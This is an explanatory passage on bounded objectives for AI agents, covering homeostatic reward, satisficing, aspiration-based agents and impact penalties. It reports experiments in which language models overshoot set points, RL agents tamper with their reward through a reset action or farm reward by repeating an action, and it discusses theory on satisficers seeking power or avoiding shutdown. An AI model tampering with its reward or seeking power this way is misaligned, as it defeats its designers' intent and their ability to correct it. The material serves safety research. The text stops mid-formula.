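A loss-averse agent still counts every extra widget as a gain. With a *set point*, an outcome above the desired level counts as bad, as does one below it. Living bodies work this way. Too much water, salt or warmth harms an animal, and so does too little. Biologists call the process that keeps such quantities in range *homeostasis*, and *homeostatic reinforcement learning* bases an agent's reward on it.

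In theory, an agent with a set point can earn only a limited amount of reward, so it has little to gain from going to extremes. But in experiments, a language model has overshot a set point by thousands of units. Trained agents have also satisfied their needs while failing at tasks that would have earned them more reward.

### How drive becomes reward

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published the theory in 2014, and Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tests a simple version of it. The agent has one or more needs, each with a set point. Its *drive*, D, measures how far the needs are from their set points. The reward for each step is the amount by which the drive falls:

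reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose the factory agent's only need is to keep 100 widgets in the warehouse, and its drive is the square of the stock's distance from 100, measured in tens of widgets. With 70 widgets in stock, the drive is 3² = 9.

| Widgets made | New stock | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 1 | 8 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 | 9 |
| 60 | 130 | 9 | 0 |
| 930 | 1,000 | 8,100 | −8,091 |

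The agent does best by making 30 widgets and stopping, and it can't earn more by working for longer. Over three days, its rewards add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

Since the drive is never negative, the total can't exceed the starting drive, D₀, which is 9 here. If customers buy 30 widgets, the agent loses 9 points and can earn them back by refilling the warehouse, so it gains nothing by letting the stock run down on purpose. As with potential-based shaping, this works only because the agent loses points when the drive rises as well as gaining them when it falls.

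Without discounting, the agent cares only about the final drive, so a warehouse that stands empty all year and is full on the last day earns as much as one that is always full. Discounting fixes this. In a task that never ends, the formula that Metoyer derives becomes

total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The second part is a weighted average of the drive on all later days. With γ = 0.9, refilling the warehouse at once earns 9 points, while refilling it a day later earns 8.1. The agent therefore does best by reducing its drive quickly and keeping it low. Keramati and Gutkin proved in general that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to seeking physiological stability.

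(A true shaping bonus would also discount each new drive, which would leave the agent with no preference about its stock.)

An agent with several needs also has a reason to leave one resource for another. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) describes agents that move around a grid of several resources, each of which raises a different internal level. An agent that stays where one resource is plentiful can fill that need, but its other levels keep falling. If the reward is the reduction in squared distance from the set points, the agent usually gains most by raising the level furthest below its set point. Moving a level from 3 units below its set point to 2 earns 5 points, while moving it from 1 to 0 earns only 1.

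### The case for bounded needs

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues that bounded objectives lower the stakes of optimisation and so weaken the incentive for extreme actions. Because too much of something harms the agent's own objective, designers don't have to foresee each side effect and write a penalty for it. For example, a factory agent with a target of 100 widgets has no reason to take the neighbours' steel once it has 100 in stock.

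Having several needs is meant to add protection, because a surplus of food doesn't make up for a lack of water. Pihlakas also proposes treating many safety objectives as soft constraints. The agent could trade off a small deviation, but the weight on a deviation would grow exponentially with its size, so even a large profit couldn't easily outweigh a serious safety problem. For objectives with no natural upper limit, such as business performance, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns instead of a set point.

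Another argument comes from animals. A hungry animal looks for food, eats and then stops looking, so what it wants changes many times a day. In one line of experiments, animals deprived of salt for the first time immediately went after salt water they had previously disliked, without having to relearn their behaviour by trial and error. Fairly simple control loops, many of them in the brain's hypothalamus, can apparently redirect a much more complicated learner. Even insects have such loops, which suggests that the underlying algorithm is simple.

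If engineers could copy this ability from brains, they could weaken an AI agent's objective once the agent had done enough, or correct a mistake in the objective, without retraining the agent. But nobody knows in detail how brains do it. An ordinary policy is trained for one reward function, and there is no general reason to expect it to adapt when that function changes.

We can also describe a hungry animal as an ordinary maximiser. Its reward depends on how full its stomach is, and its stomach is part of the state. A reinforcement learner that can observe its own hunger could learn to eat when hungry and rest when full while still maximising one fixed reward function. On this view, a set point moderates an agent's behaviour through the shape of the reward, and doesn't make the agent any more willing to accept correction.

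A cap on reward also doesn't limit how hard an agent works to keep what it has. If thieves might empty the warehouse, an agent with exactly 100 widgets can still raise its expected reward by building a fortress around them. Other needs might distract it, but it could build a machine to guard the widgets in the meantime.

### Keeping food in range

Pihlakas tested agents in grids with 25 open squares each. In one task, more food was always better. In others, the agent had to keep its food level, or both its food and drink levels, within a range. In one of these tasks, it could also collect gold. Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) for about a million steps each. The language model GPT-4o-mini learned from a single 400-step practice episode in its prompt. The grid layout changed between training and testing.

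| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More food is better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food and drink in range, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |

When more food was better, DQN and GPT-4o-mini did almost perfectly, PPO scored less than half as much, and A2C did slightly worse than random movement. When the agents had to keep food in range, all of them did about as badly as random movement. Simple handwritten rules did well at both tasks. Using the same layout throughout training and testing helped only a little, raising the best trained agent's score on the second task to −72.91.

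These agents may have starved instead of overeating. In the food-and-drink task, GPT-4o-mini scored exactly −185.50, twice its score for food alone. All three versions of A2C also averaged exactly −185.50 when they trained and tested on a fixed layout. Different agents on different maps would probably not get identical scores if they had eaten and drunk varying amounts, so they most likely consumed nothing. That would be a failure to learn, so it wouldn't be evidence that agents pursue bounded goals without limit.

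### Language models that overshoot

A test without any map did produce clear overshooting. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models now well out of date, to keep a level near a target. At each step, the model chose how much to add, then the level changed by a random whole number between −5 and 3. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. If the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of that distance. Each model had ten attempts of 100 steps and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

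Both models largely succeeded with one level. With two independent levels, A and B, both models sometimes drove one level far above its target. In one attempt, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for 41 steps. It then began adding to B although B was already high enough, and by step 96 B was 232 units above its target.

In another attempt, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added to B at step 31, when B was already 301 units too high. It added 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and continued this pattern with a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325, leaving B 10,984 units above its target, while A was only 6 units below. By the stated formula, the model earned 325 points for that addition and lost 109,840 for B's excess.

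The models also neglected one of two objectives when neither had an upper limit. At each step, they could add up to 10 units, divided between two totals. Each extra unit earned less as its total grew, and a separate penalty discouraged imbalance. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the same total from step 11 onwards, and finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. By then, adding 10 units to the smaller total would have earned nearly seven times as much as adding them to the larger one. Telling the models to balance the objectives improved their performance but didn't prevent every failure.

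Both models lost points for overshooting, so neither was exploiting a flaw in the reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several causes, including tendencies to fall back on maximising and to repeat earlier outputs, but they didn't test any of them. Repetition fits the worst case well, because a text predictor can easily continue a sequence such as 15, 20, 25, 30 regardless of the target.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta did not report how often the models failed. They explain that averages would hide the pattern, because failures began at different steps and affected different objectives. Some attempts went well until the end, but a model that had started to overshoot usually didn't recover.

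In the tests, these models sometimes lost track of a set point in their instructions. Neither model had been trained on the homeostatic reward used in the tests, so the results don't show how a model would behave after training on one.

### Agents that can reset their own needs

Metoyer trained agents on a homeostatic reward and gave some of them an easy way to tamper with it. The experiments used two small tasks from the MiniGrid collection. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Finishing earns up to 1 point, with less for slower solutions.

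The agent also needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each of these three needs starts at 0.5 and grows slowly to a limit of 1. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while a pick-up or a door event reduces the matching need to zero. The drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Needs can't fall below zero, so this reward has no penalty for excess. Once a need reaches zero, relieving it again gives no reward until it grows back.

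Both tasks include an action called "done" that normally has no effect. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Under Everitt and colleagues' theory of tampering, this changes the reward function's input but not the function itself. Using the action at the start earns the full 0.75. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, using it again ten steps later earns only about 0.012, which is no more than the agent lost while the needs grew.

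The cap therefore applies to tampering too. An agent that never finishes the task can't earn more than 0.75 in total, however often it presses the button. To check whether finishing gives a higher return, Metoyer computed the returns of successful routes on 200 layouts of each task. At the growth rates used in the tampering experiments, the best route was to press the button once or twice and then finish the task, which always returned at least 1.46.

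The agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, for 2 million steps per run. "Normalisation" in the table means rescaling the advantages within each batch, much as GRPO does within a group of answers.

| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved with reset | Solved without reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
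| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across all DoorKey runs, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset action and 71 of 80 without it. Those with the reset action kept their needs low and collected between 93% and 96% of the maximum satiation reward. But they mostly failed to learn the task, even though also finishing it would have more than doubled their total return.

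The agents' policies stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they had learned to tamper obsessively. An agent choosing equally among its seven actions would press the button 14% of the time, and the typical share of button presses in the four DoorKey settings ranged from 6% to 27%. The agents picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer concludes that PPO failed to learn the task but adjusted how often it pressed the button to how fast the needs grew.

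### Why did the agents fail?

The reset removes guidance that the satiation reward would otherwise provide. An agent that picks up the key early in an episode normally earns about 0.25 for doing so and a similar amount for opening the door, so the reward leads it towards the goal. If it has just reset its needs, the key and the door earn it almost nothing, and it is no better off than an agent with only the task reward.

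That could account for the failures in DoorKey with normalisation off, where agents with only the task reward also solved none of 20 runs. But with normalisation on, agents did worse when they also had a satiation reward that they could reset. With only the task reward, they solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs and KeyCorridor in all 20. With the resettable reward added, they solved DoorKey in one run and KeyCorridor in none.

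Metoyer suggested an explanation for the extra harm but did not test it. A random agent would press the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which would keep its needs low and earn it most of the satiation reward before it had learned anything. What it could still learn from that reward would mostly be when to press. Every press brings relief, but a random agent rarely reaches the goal, so after normalisation the relief might outweigh the reward for success.

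Some of the records fit this account. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the reset action, the agent reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. It later failed in 77 of those runs, but only 7 of the 77 showed signs that it had first learned how to reach the goal. In the other 70, the agent seems to have reached it by luck and learned little from it.

Another possible cause is the small bonus for acting randomly that PPO commonly includes. Once an almost random policy meets the agent's needs, the agent may have little reason to give up that bonus by acting less randomly. Metoyer didn't vary the size of the bonus and used only one algorithm and two small tasks, so the result may not hold for other learners.

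### Charging for the reset

A small charge for pressing the button solved the problem in DoorKey. These runs used normalisation and a growth rate of 1/160.

| Cost per press | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that only about 3 of 20 runs would succeed at a penalty of 0.1 per press. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stops using the button once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, and the trained agents also responded to the higher penalty. A random agent presses the button 91 times per episode, so it would lose about 9 points at a penalty of 0.1, far more than it could earn from everything else, but only 0.9 points at a penalty of 0.01.

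The penalty for pressing the button is outside the homeostatic reward, so the cap doesn't limit how much an agent can lose by pressing it. The designer also has to know which action is tampering. That is easy in MiniGrid, but a designer who can identify the button could usually remove it instead.

### Repeating an action to relieve a need

Agents without the reset action could still exploit the reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which Metoyer calls *farming*. In DoorKey with normalisation on, it became more common as the needs grew faster. No agent did it at a growth rate of 1/160, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

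As with the reset action, the agents that farmed settled into behaviour that gave them less reward than solving the task would have. At a still faster growth rate of 1/20, they received between −1.54 and −1.27 in satiation reward per episode. They kept relieving the need to pick things up while the other two needs rose almost to their limits.

The evidence is more encouraging with normalisation off. No agent farmed in 100 DoorKey runs with the bounded reward. When Metoyer replaced that reward with a fixed bonus for every pick-up or door event, with no cap, agents farmed in 20 of 20 runs. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned about 77 points, so farming did increase their score this time. A cap may therefore protect against farming, even though it didn't protect against the reset action.

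Without normalisation, agents with only the task reward failed to learn DoorKey at all, so turning it off isn't a general remedy. Normalisation isn't always harmful, either. In KeyCorridor, agents often picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all stopped, and every run solved the task. Metoyer had predicted persistent farming in 12 of 20 runs at the fastest growth rate but found none.

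That was one of several wrong predictions. Metoyer wrote down the predictions for each round of experiments in advance, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses they covered were not supported. One of those nine was that needs that keep growing back would speed up learning by adding urgency. The typical agent with growing needs first solved DoorKey after about 312,000 steps, versus 283,000 for one whose needs never grew back. The reward seems to have helped mainly because the agent got it once for the key and once for the door.

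Metoyer also failed to find out why agents farm. One attempt used a formula based on how much reward an agent could save through a cycle of dropping and picking up the key. The formula predicted that heavier discounting would reduce the number of farmers to at most 2 in 10, but 7 in 10 still farmed. Another hypothesis was that agents get stuck in the habit before they discover the goal. To test it, Metoyer started some agents in the same room as the goal early in training, expecting at most 4 of 20 to farm. Ten did, compared with nine without the head start.

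## Does a target level stop an agent from maximising?

If an agent has a set point of 100 widgets, making 130 is worse than making 100. A target is less strict, because the agent only has to reach it. The economist Herbert Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*. A satisficer stops searching once it finds an option above a certain level, as someone looking for a flat might take the first one that is good enough. Simon's idea leaves open what an agent should do about plans that go far beyond the target, and formal versions of satisficing differ on this.

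### Three formal versions

The table applies three versions of a target level to a factory with a target of 100 widgets. In the loosest version, the agent accepts any plan whose average result is at or above the target. In another, it maximises a capped reward, so widgets beyond the hundredth add no reward. In the strictest, it accepts only plans whose average result equals the target.

| Plan | Average output | "At least 100 on average" | Score with a cap of 100 | "Exactly 100 on average" |
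|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | Accepts | 100 | Accepts |
| 1,000 for certain | 1,000 | Accepts | 100 | Rejects |
| Even chances of 1,000 and none | 500 | Accepts | 50 | Rejects |
| A 1-in-10,000 chance of a million, otherwise none | 100 | Accepts | 0.01 | Accepts |

The "at least" rule accepts every plan in the table, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it picks among them. If it starts its search with ordinary plans and takes the first acceptable one, it will probably make 100 widgets. But as *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* points out, an agent with this kind of goal could still choose to maximise. It could also build a second agent that maximises widgets, since the rule accepts that plan too.

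The cap rules out both gambles but gives the agent no reason to prefer 100 widgets to 1,000. The "exactly" rule excludes the certain 1,000 but allows a gamble that almost always produces nothing and very occasionally produces a million.

### What a cap leaves to gain

An agent with a capped reward can still raise its expected score by making success more likely. Suppose the factory agent is 99% sure of making its 100 widgets and would otherwise make none, so its expected score is 99. A spare machine that makes it 99.9% sure raises the score by 0.9. A second machine that makes it 99.99% sure adds 0.09. Each gain is a tenth of the last but never zero, so if the agent loses nothing by acquiring more resources, it keeps acquiring them. It might also recount the widgets endlessly, or make itself harder to switch off.

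If each machine the agent buys takes 1 point off its reward, these gains are too small for it to buy even one for a single day's work. But if the machines last for ever and the agent has to deliver 100 widgets every day, with γ = 0.99 the first machine is worth 90 points and the second 9. The agent buys both, and stops only because a third would be worth 0.9 points, less than the 1 point deducted for buying it.

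An agent that believes it could lose a lot, as in Ebtekar and Cohen's design, would have less reason to try unfamiliar ways of gaining the last fraction of a per cent.

An agent that accepts anything averaging at least 99 has no reason either to buy the machines or to avoid buying them.

### Do satisficers seek power?

Staying switched on and controlling resources are useful for many goals, so researchers often worry that a capable maximiser would seek power. The AI researcher Alexander Turner has argued that satisficers tend to seek power too.

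*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) introduces its argument with a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. Death has the highest value in two of them, so a maximiser survives in the other four.

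Turner's satisficer picks with equal probability among all endings whose value is above a threshold. If the threshold is 8, only the ending worth 10 passes, so the satisficer acts like a maximiser. If the threshold is 3, two endings pass. Death is one of them in four of the six cases, and the satisficer then chooses it half the time. In the other two cases it always survives. Averaged over all six cases, it survives two-thirds of the time at either threshold.

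Lowering the threshold doesn't help because the tendency comes from the number of possible outcomes. Pac-Man has two ways to survive and one way to die. If a factory agent could bring about 1,000 outcomes while switched on and only one while switched off, the ratio would be 1,000 to 1 in favour of staying on.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if rearranging its goal can redirect it. More precisely, given a smaller and a larger set of outcomes, every goal that leads the agent to the smaller set must have several rearranged versions that lead it to the larger one. They prove that such agents choose the larger set under most versions of any goal. In a blog post on the paper, Turner lists satisficers "as I formalized them" and agents that minimise expected utility among the designs covered.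 The argument extends to any rule that depends only on a plan's expected utility, including one that selects plans whose expected utility equals a target.

This argument depends on what the agent chooses between. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose only climbing down avoids death. If an agent assigns values to the moves themselves, most versions of its goal favour one of the other four, and it dies. But if it assigns values to where it will end up later, most versions favour climbing down. The argument therefore applies to agents that can pick a distant outcome and work out how to reach it, not to agents that act at random.

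It also counts every rearrangement of a goal equally, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling values among outcomes, so the count doesn't give the probability that a particular factory agent will resist being switched off. One reader of Turner's post commented that it isn't clear how to think about power-seeking defined this way.

Turner has also said that these arguments probably don't apply to the real-world policies that people call satisficing. I think he is right about most trained policies. A policy that has learned to make about 100 widgets repeats what training reinforced, and doesn't draw at random from every outcome it could bring about. Turner and Tadepalli also caution that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals. Their result is a stronger objection to a planner that searches widely and accepts any outcome above a threshold.

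### Carrying a target forward

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, develops agents that aim for a target without maximising anything. In the project's simplest design, the agent tries to make the average total of some quantity equal a chosen number. *Aspiration-based designs 2* explains the method using the example of a household robot that shops for apples.

The robot can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Before acting, it calculates the lowest and highest average number of apples it could get after each choice: 3 and 6 for walking, 2 and 4 for the bus, and 0 for staying at home.

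Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. The robot might take the bus, which can yield an average of 2 to 4 apples, so the target is a quarter of the way along that range. If the robot reaches the market, where it can get 3 to 6 apples, it sets a new target a quarter of the way along the new range, at 3.75. It then buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two-thirds of the time, it averages 2.5 apples over all trips.

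The robot might instead consider only walking and staying at home. Neither can average 2.5, so it aims for the nearest value each can reach, which is 3 for walking and 0 for staying at home. It walks with probability 5/6, buys one pack if it does, and again averages 2.5.

The method always meets a target between the lowest and highest achievable averages, provided the robot's model of the world is correct. Randomising between two actions in the right proportion keeps the average on target. Keeping the same relative position within the range after each step also keeps the average on target, because an action's range is the average of the ranges of the situations it can lead to, including anything gained along the way.

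The method can still lead to extreme behaviour. When neither action can achieve the target, the agent chooses between one that overshoots and one that undershoots. It then gets as little as possible after overshooting, or as much as possible after undershooting. *Aspiration-based designs 2* suggests calculating the ranges from more moderate policies instead of the most extreme ones.

### Targets for several quantities

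*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes an *aspiration set*, a range of acceptable combinations of averages. One of its examples is an agent that must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent doesn't combine apples, oranges and money into one score, and it gains nothing by paying less than the limit.

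This example has three quantities, so the agent first finds four reference policies. Their average results form the corners of a triangular pyramid, and the agent can achieve any point inside it by mixing them. The corners need to surround at least part of the aspiration set. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It picks one action by any method it likes, plus one action in the direction of each corner.
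2. For each action, it shifts the aspiration set, and shrinks it if necessary, until it fits inside what that action can achieve.
3. It chooses probabilities that keep the overall average inside the current aspiration set, while giving the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.
4. It acts, sees the result, and shifts and shrinks the set again to fit what it can still achieve.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's average totals fall within the original set. The proof requires a finite environment with known probabilities, in which the agent never returns to the same state. If a task has a deadline, including the time in the state can meet the last condition. The amount of calculation per step grows polynomially with the number of quantities. Finding the reference policies might take much longer, but in numerical experiments the number of attempts grew only in proportion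 to the number of quantities.

Shrinking the target set can make an agent more moderate than its instructions require. If the target is "at least 99 widgets", the agent starts out as a satisficer that accepts any number from 99 up to the maximum. After a few steps, the set may no longer include the largest number the agent could still make.

An aspiration set can also limit probabilities. The owner could ask for at least a 99% chance of filling the order and at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of making more than 1,000 widgets. The second limit would rule out the gamble on a million.

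### The same average from very different plans

Without such a limit, the gamble meets the target, since a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million widgets yields 100 widgets on average. *Aspiration-based designs 2* gives a more alarming example. An agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with odds that make the expected temperature match the target.

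Hitting a target on average can be enough for small, repeated tasks. If a household eats 21 apples a week and keeps about five in reserve, buying too many one week and too few the next does little harm. The household can also adjust its target each week, asking for 23 apples if it has three left. But a later adjustment would not undo an error that caused an ice age.

Dima and colleagues therefore use secondary criteria, such as the variance of the results, to choose among actions that meet the target. Making exactly 100 widgets has a standard deviation of 0, while the gamble on a million has one of about 10,000. Preferring low variance would steer the agent away from the gamble, but not from a harmful plan that reliably produces 100 widgets.

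Another criterion, *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state, whether through a malfunction or on purpose. If each action has only one possible outcome, this is the natural logarithm of the number of courses of action available to the agent. A state with ten scores 2.3, and a state with 1,000 scores 6.9. Preferring low scores steers the agent away from states with many options, which Turner's argument predicts it will seek. The agent also no longer judges plans by expected utility alone, so Turner's argument doesn't automatically apply.

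The agent can also prefer actions similar to those of a default policy, perhaps one learned from people doing the same job.

Dima and colleagues advise against minimising any of these criteria outright, because that would be another form of extreme optimisation. They suggest combining the criteria into a penalty and choosing actions at random, with lower probabilities for actions with higher penalties. If two actions have penalties of 1 and 3, an agent using the simplest version of their formula still picks the worse one 12% of the time. Multiplying the penalties by five reduces that to about 0.005%, but brings the agent close to always minimising the penalty. Their experiments measured how hard the reference policies are to find, but did not test whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

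The evidence on learning is also limited. Dima and colleagues say that preliminary experiments with a single quantity suggest an agent could learn the reference policies by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports on a two-month project, supervised by Heitzig, that adapted Q-learning to aim for a chosen average reward. The early results were promising mainly in *bandit problems*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

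### How a target affects learning

Other researchers have studied targets in bandit problems in more detail. *Risk-sensitive satisficing* (RS) is a rule that gives each option the value

n(E − R)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried it, E is its average reward so far, and R is the target. The agent always chooses the option with the highest value.

*Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) illustrates the rule with two options. Option A has averaged 0.4 over seven tries and option B has averaged 0.6 over two. If the target is 0.7, A is worth −2.1 and B −0.2, so the agent tries B, the less familiar option. If the target is 0.3, A is worth 0.7 and B 0.6, so the agent stays with A even though B has the higher average.

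*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) explains this behaviour another way. The agent acts as if it estimated each option's payoff by mixing the option's observed average with the target, giving the target more weight the less often it has tried that option. It therefore treats an untried option as if it would exactly meet the target. Once a familiar option has beaten the target, no untried option looks better, so the agent stops exploring.

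A target level does limit maximising. If one option succeeds 60% of the time, another succeeds 90% of the time, and the target is 50%, the agent may settle on the first and permanently give up an average of 0.3 successes per choice. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one option beats the target, the agent eventually chooses only options that do. On average, each try changes an option's value by its true success rate minus the target, so the value of an option below the target keeps falling until the agent stops choosing it.

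Their other main result concerns *regret*, the expected reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option every time. Without prior knowledge of the payoffs, regret keeps growing at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. With RS, it stays below a fixed limit if the target lies between the success rates of the best and second-best options. For success rates of 51% and 49%, their formula gives a limit of about 50 lost successes, however long the agent continues. For 50.1% and 49.9%, the limit is about 500. (The proof uses some approximations, but regret stayed below the limit in simulations.)

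If only the best option meets the target, the satisficer becomes a maximiser. To set such a target, the designer has to know roughly how good the best option is, which Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call a type of "cheating".

In *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025) tested a version of RS that uses a neural network to predict payoffs from information about the current situation. On an artificial dataset and a set of space shuttle sensor readings, it had the lowest regret of the methods they compared. They set the target in advance and, like Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, judged the agent by how close it came to the maximum, so their test measured how efficiently the agent learned, not whether the target restrained it.

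An agent keeps exploring indefinitely if no option can reach its target. Shinriki and colleagues gave agents eight options with random success rates and a target of 1.0, and regret under ordinary RS grew linearly. Under the RS formula, the agent ends up trying each option in proportion to 1/(R − p), where R is the target and p is the option's success rate. With a target of 1.0 and two options that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, it would still choose the worse one a sixth of the time. A factory agent with an impossible target might likewise keep returning to methods it had rarely used, including reckless ones.

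Shinriki and colleagues reduced the regret by letting the agent lower its target as it learned, although the proof of finite regret does not cover this version. When the target is too high, their rule lowers it towards the best average the agent has seen. As evidence builds up, the agent therefore settles on whichever option looks best, much as a maximiser would.

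## Can an agent be charged for changing the world more than it would have changed anyway?

A target limits how many widgets an agent has reason to make, but it doesn't cover what else the agent does along the way. An agent that wants exactly 100 widgets might still wreck a machine or block a neighbour's delivery. An *impact penalty* is meant to deal with this. The agent keeps its ordinary reward r, and the designer subtracts a charge for how far the world has moved from a default:

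reward = r − λ × d(world now, default world)

Here d measures the difference between the two worlds, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each unit of difference. The default world needn't be a good one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses the default world to measure impact, not as a standard of performance.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of what the penalty should achieve. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, but an agent making an omelette should break the eggs. Neither breakage can be undone, so a ban on irreversible changes would also prevent the agent from making the omelette. A penalty is more flexible. If an agent loses 10 points for each breakage, it won't smash the vase to save time worth 1 point, but it will break the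 eggs for an omelette worth 50.

Unlike a constant deduction, this charge depends on what the agent does, so it can change which policy is best. But it doesn't cap the reward. If d can't exceed 1, the factory agent loses at most λ a day, so making 890 extra widgets a day still increases its net reward for any λ below 890.

### The world as it was at the start

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent starts. This works if nothing else changes the world. If something else does, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, so it has a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call such prevention *interference*.

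They demonstrate it in a small grid that represents a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt on the way takes no extra time. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent with this kind of penalty may knock the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. The factory agent could likewise lock the loading bay to stop customers from collecting their widgets.

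### The world without the agent

The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalised when the sushi gets eaten. The agent also can't shift this baseline, because the baseline doesn't depend on what the agent does.

But the agent may have a reason to undo its good work, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. In another of their grids, a vase moves along a belt and will break at the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent loses points for it at every step. If the penalty is 1 point per step and 15 steps remain, the agent can avoid losing most of those 15 points by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

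Some offsetting is useful. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it afterwards. Undoing something from long ago is riskier because people may have made decisions that depend on it. As a compromise, Naiff and Goel suggest that the agent plan a limited number of steps at a time and compare each plan with doing nothing over the same period. It would then have a reason to close the door but not to reverse last year's work.

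They also describe a penalty equal to the change in the agent's distance from the default at each step, γd(next) − d(now). As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total penalty depends only on the final state. The agent can therefore make a temporary mess with no net penalty. But this doesn't prevent offsetting, because the agent is still penalised for an intact vase at the end if the default is a broken one.

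### The world after one idle step

The *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step only. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to prevent offsetting. The agent is penalised once for taking the vase off the belt, in the same step in which it earns the reward. From then on, the vase is off the belt in the baseline too, so putting it back does not reduce the penalty.

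This baseline fails to penalise *delayed effects*. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Immediately after the agent's action the vase is still intact, so the agent isn't penalised. When the vase does break, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent isn't penalised then either.

The remedy is to look ahead. After each action, the agent uses its model of the world to predict what would happen if it did nothing from then on, and compares this with what would have happened if it had also skipped the action. The vase breaks only in the first future, so the agent is penalised when it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step, with less weight on more distant steps.

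Doing nothing is a poor default to measure an agent against when it would itself lead to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, which would crash if it stopped steering. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent is not penalised if it spills the coffee while driving. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define such a default for every task.

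Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it for an agent that imagines the consequences of an action before taking it, and penalises the agent only for harmful effects.

### How much has changed?

The designer also has to choose d. One option is to ask how easily the agent could get back to the default world. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

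R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

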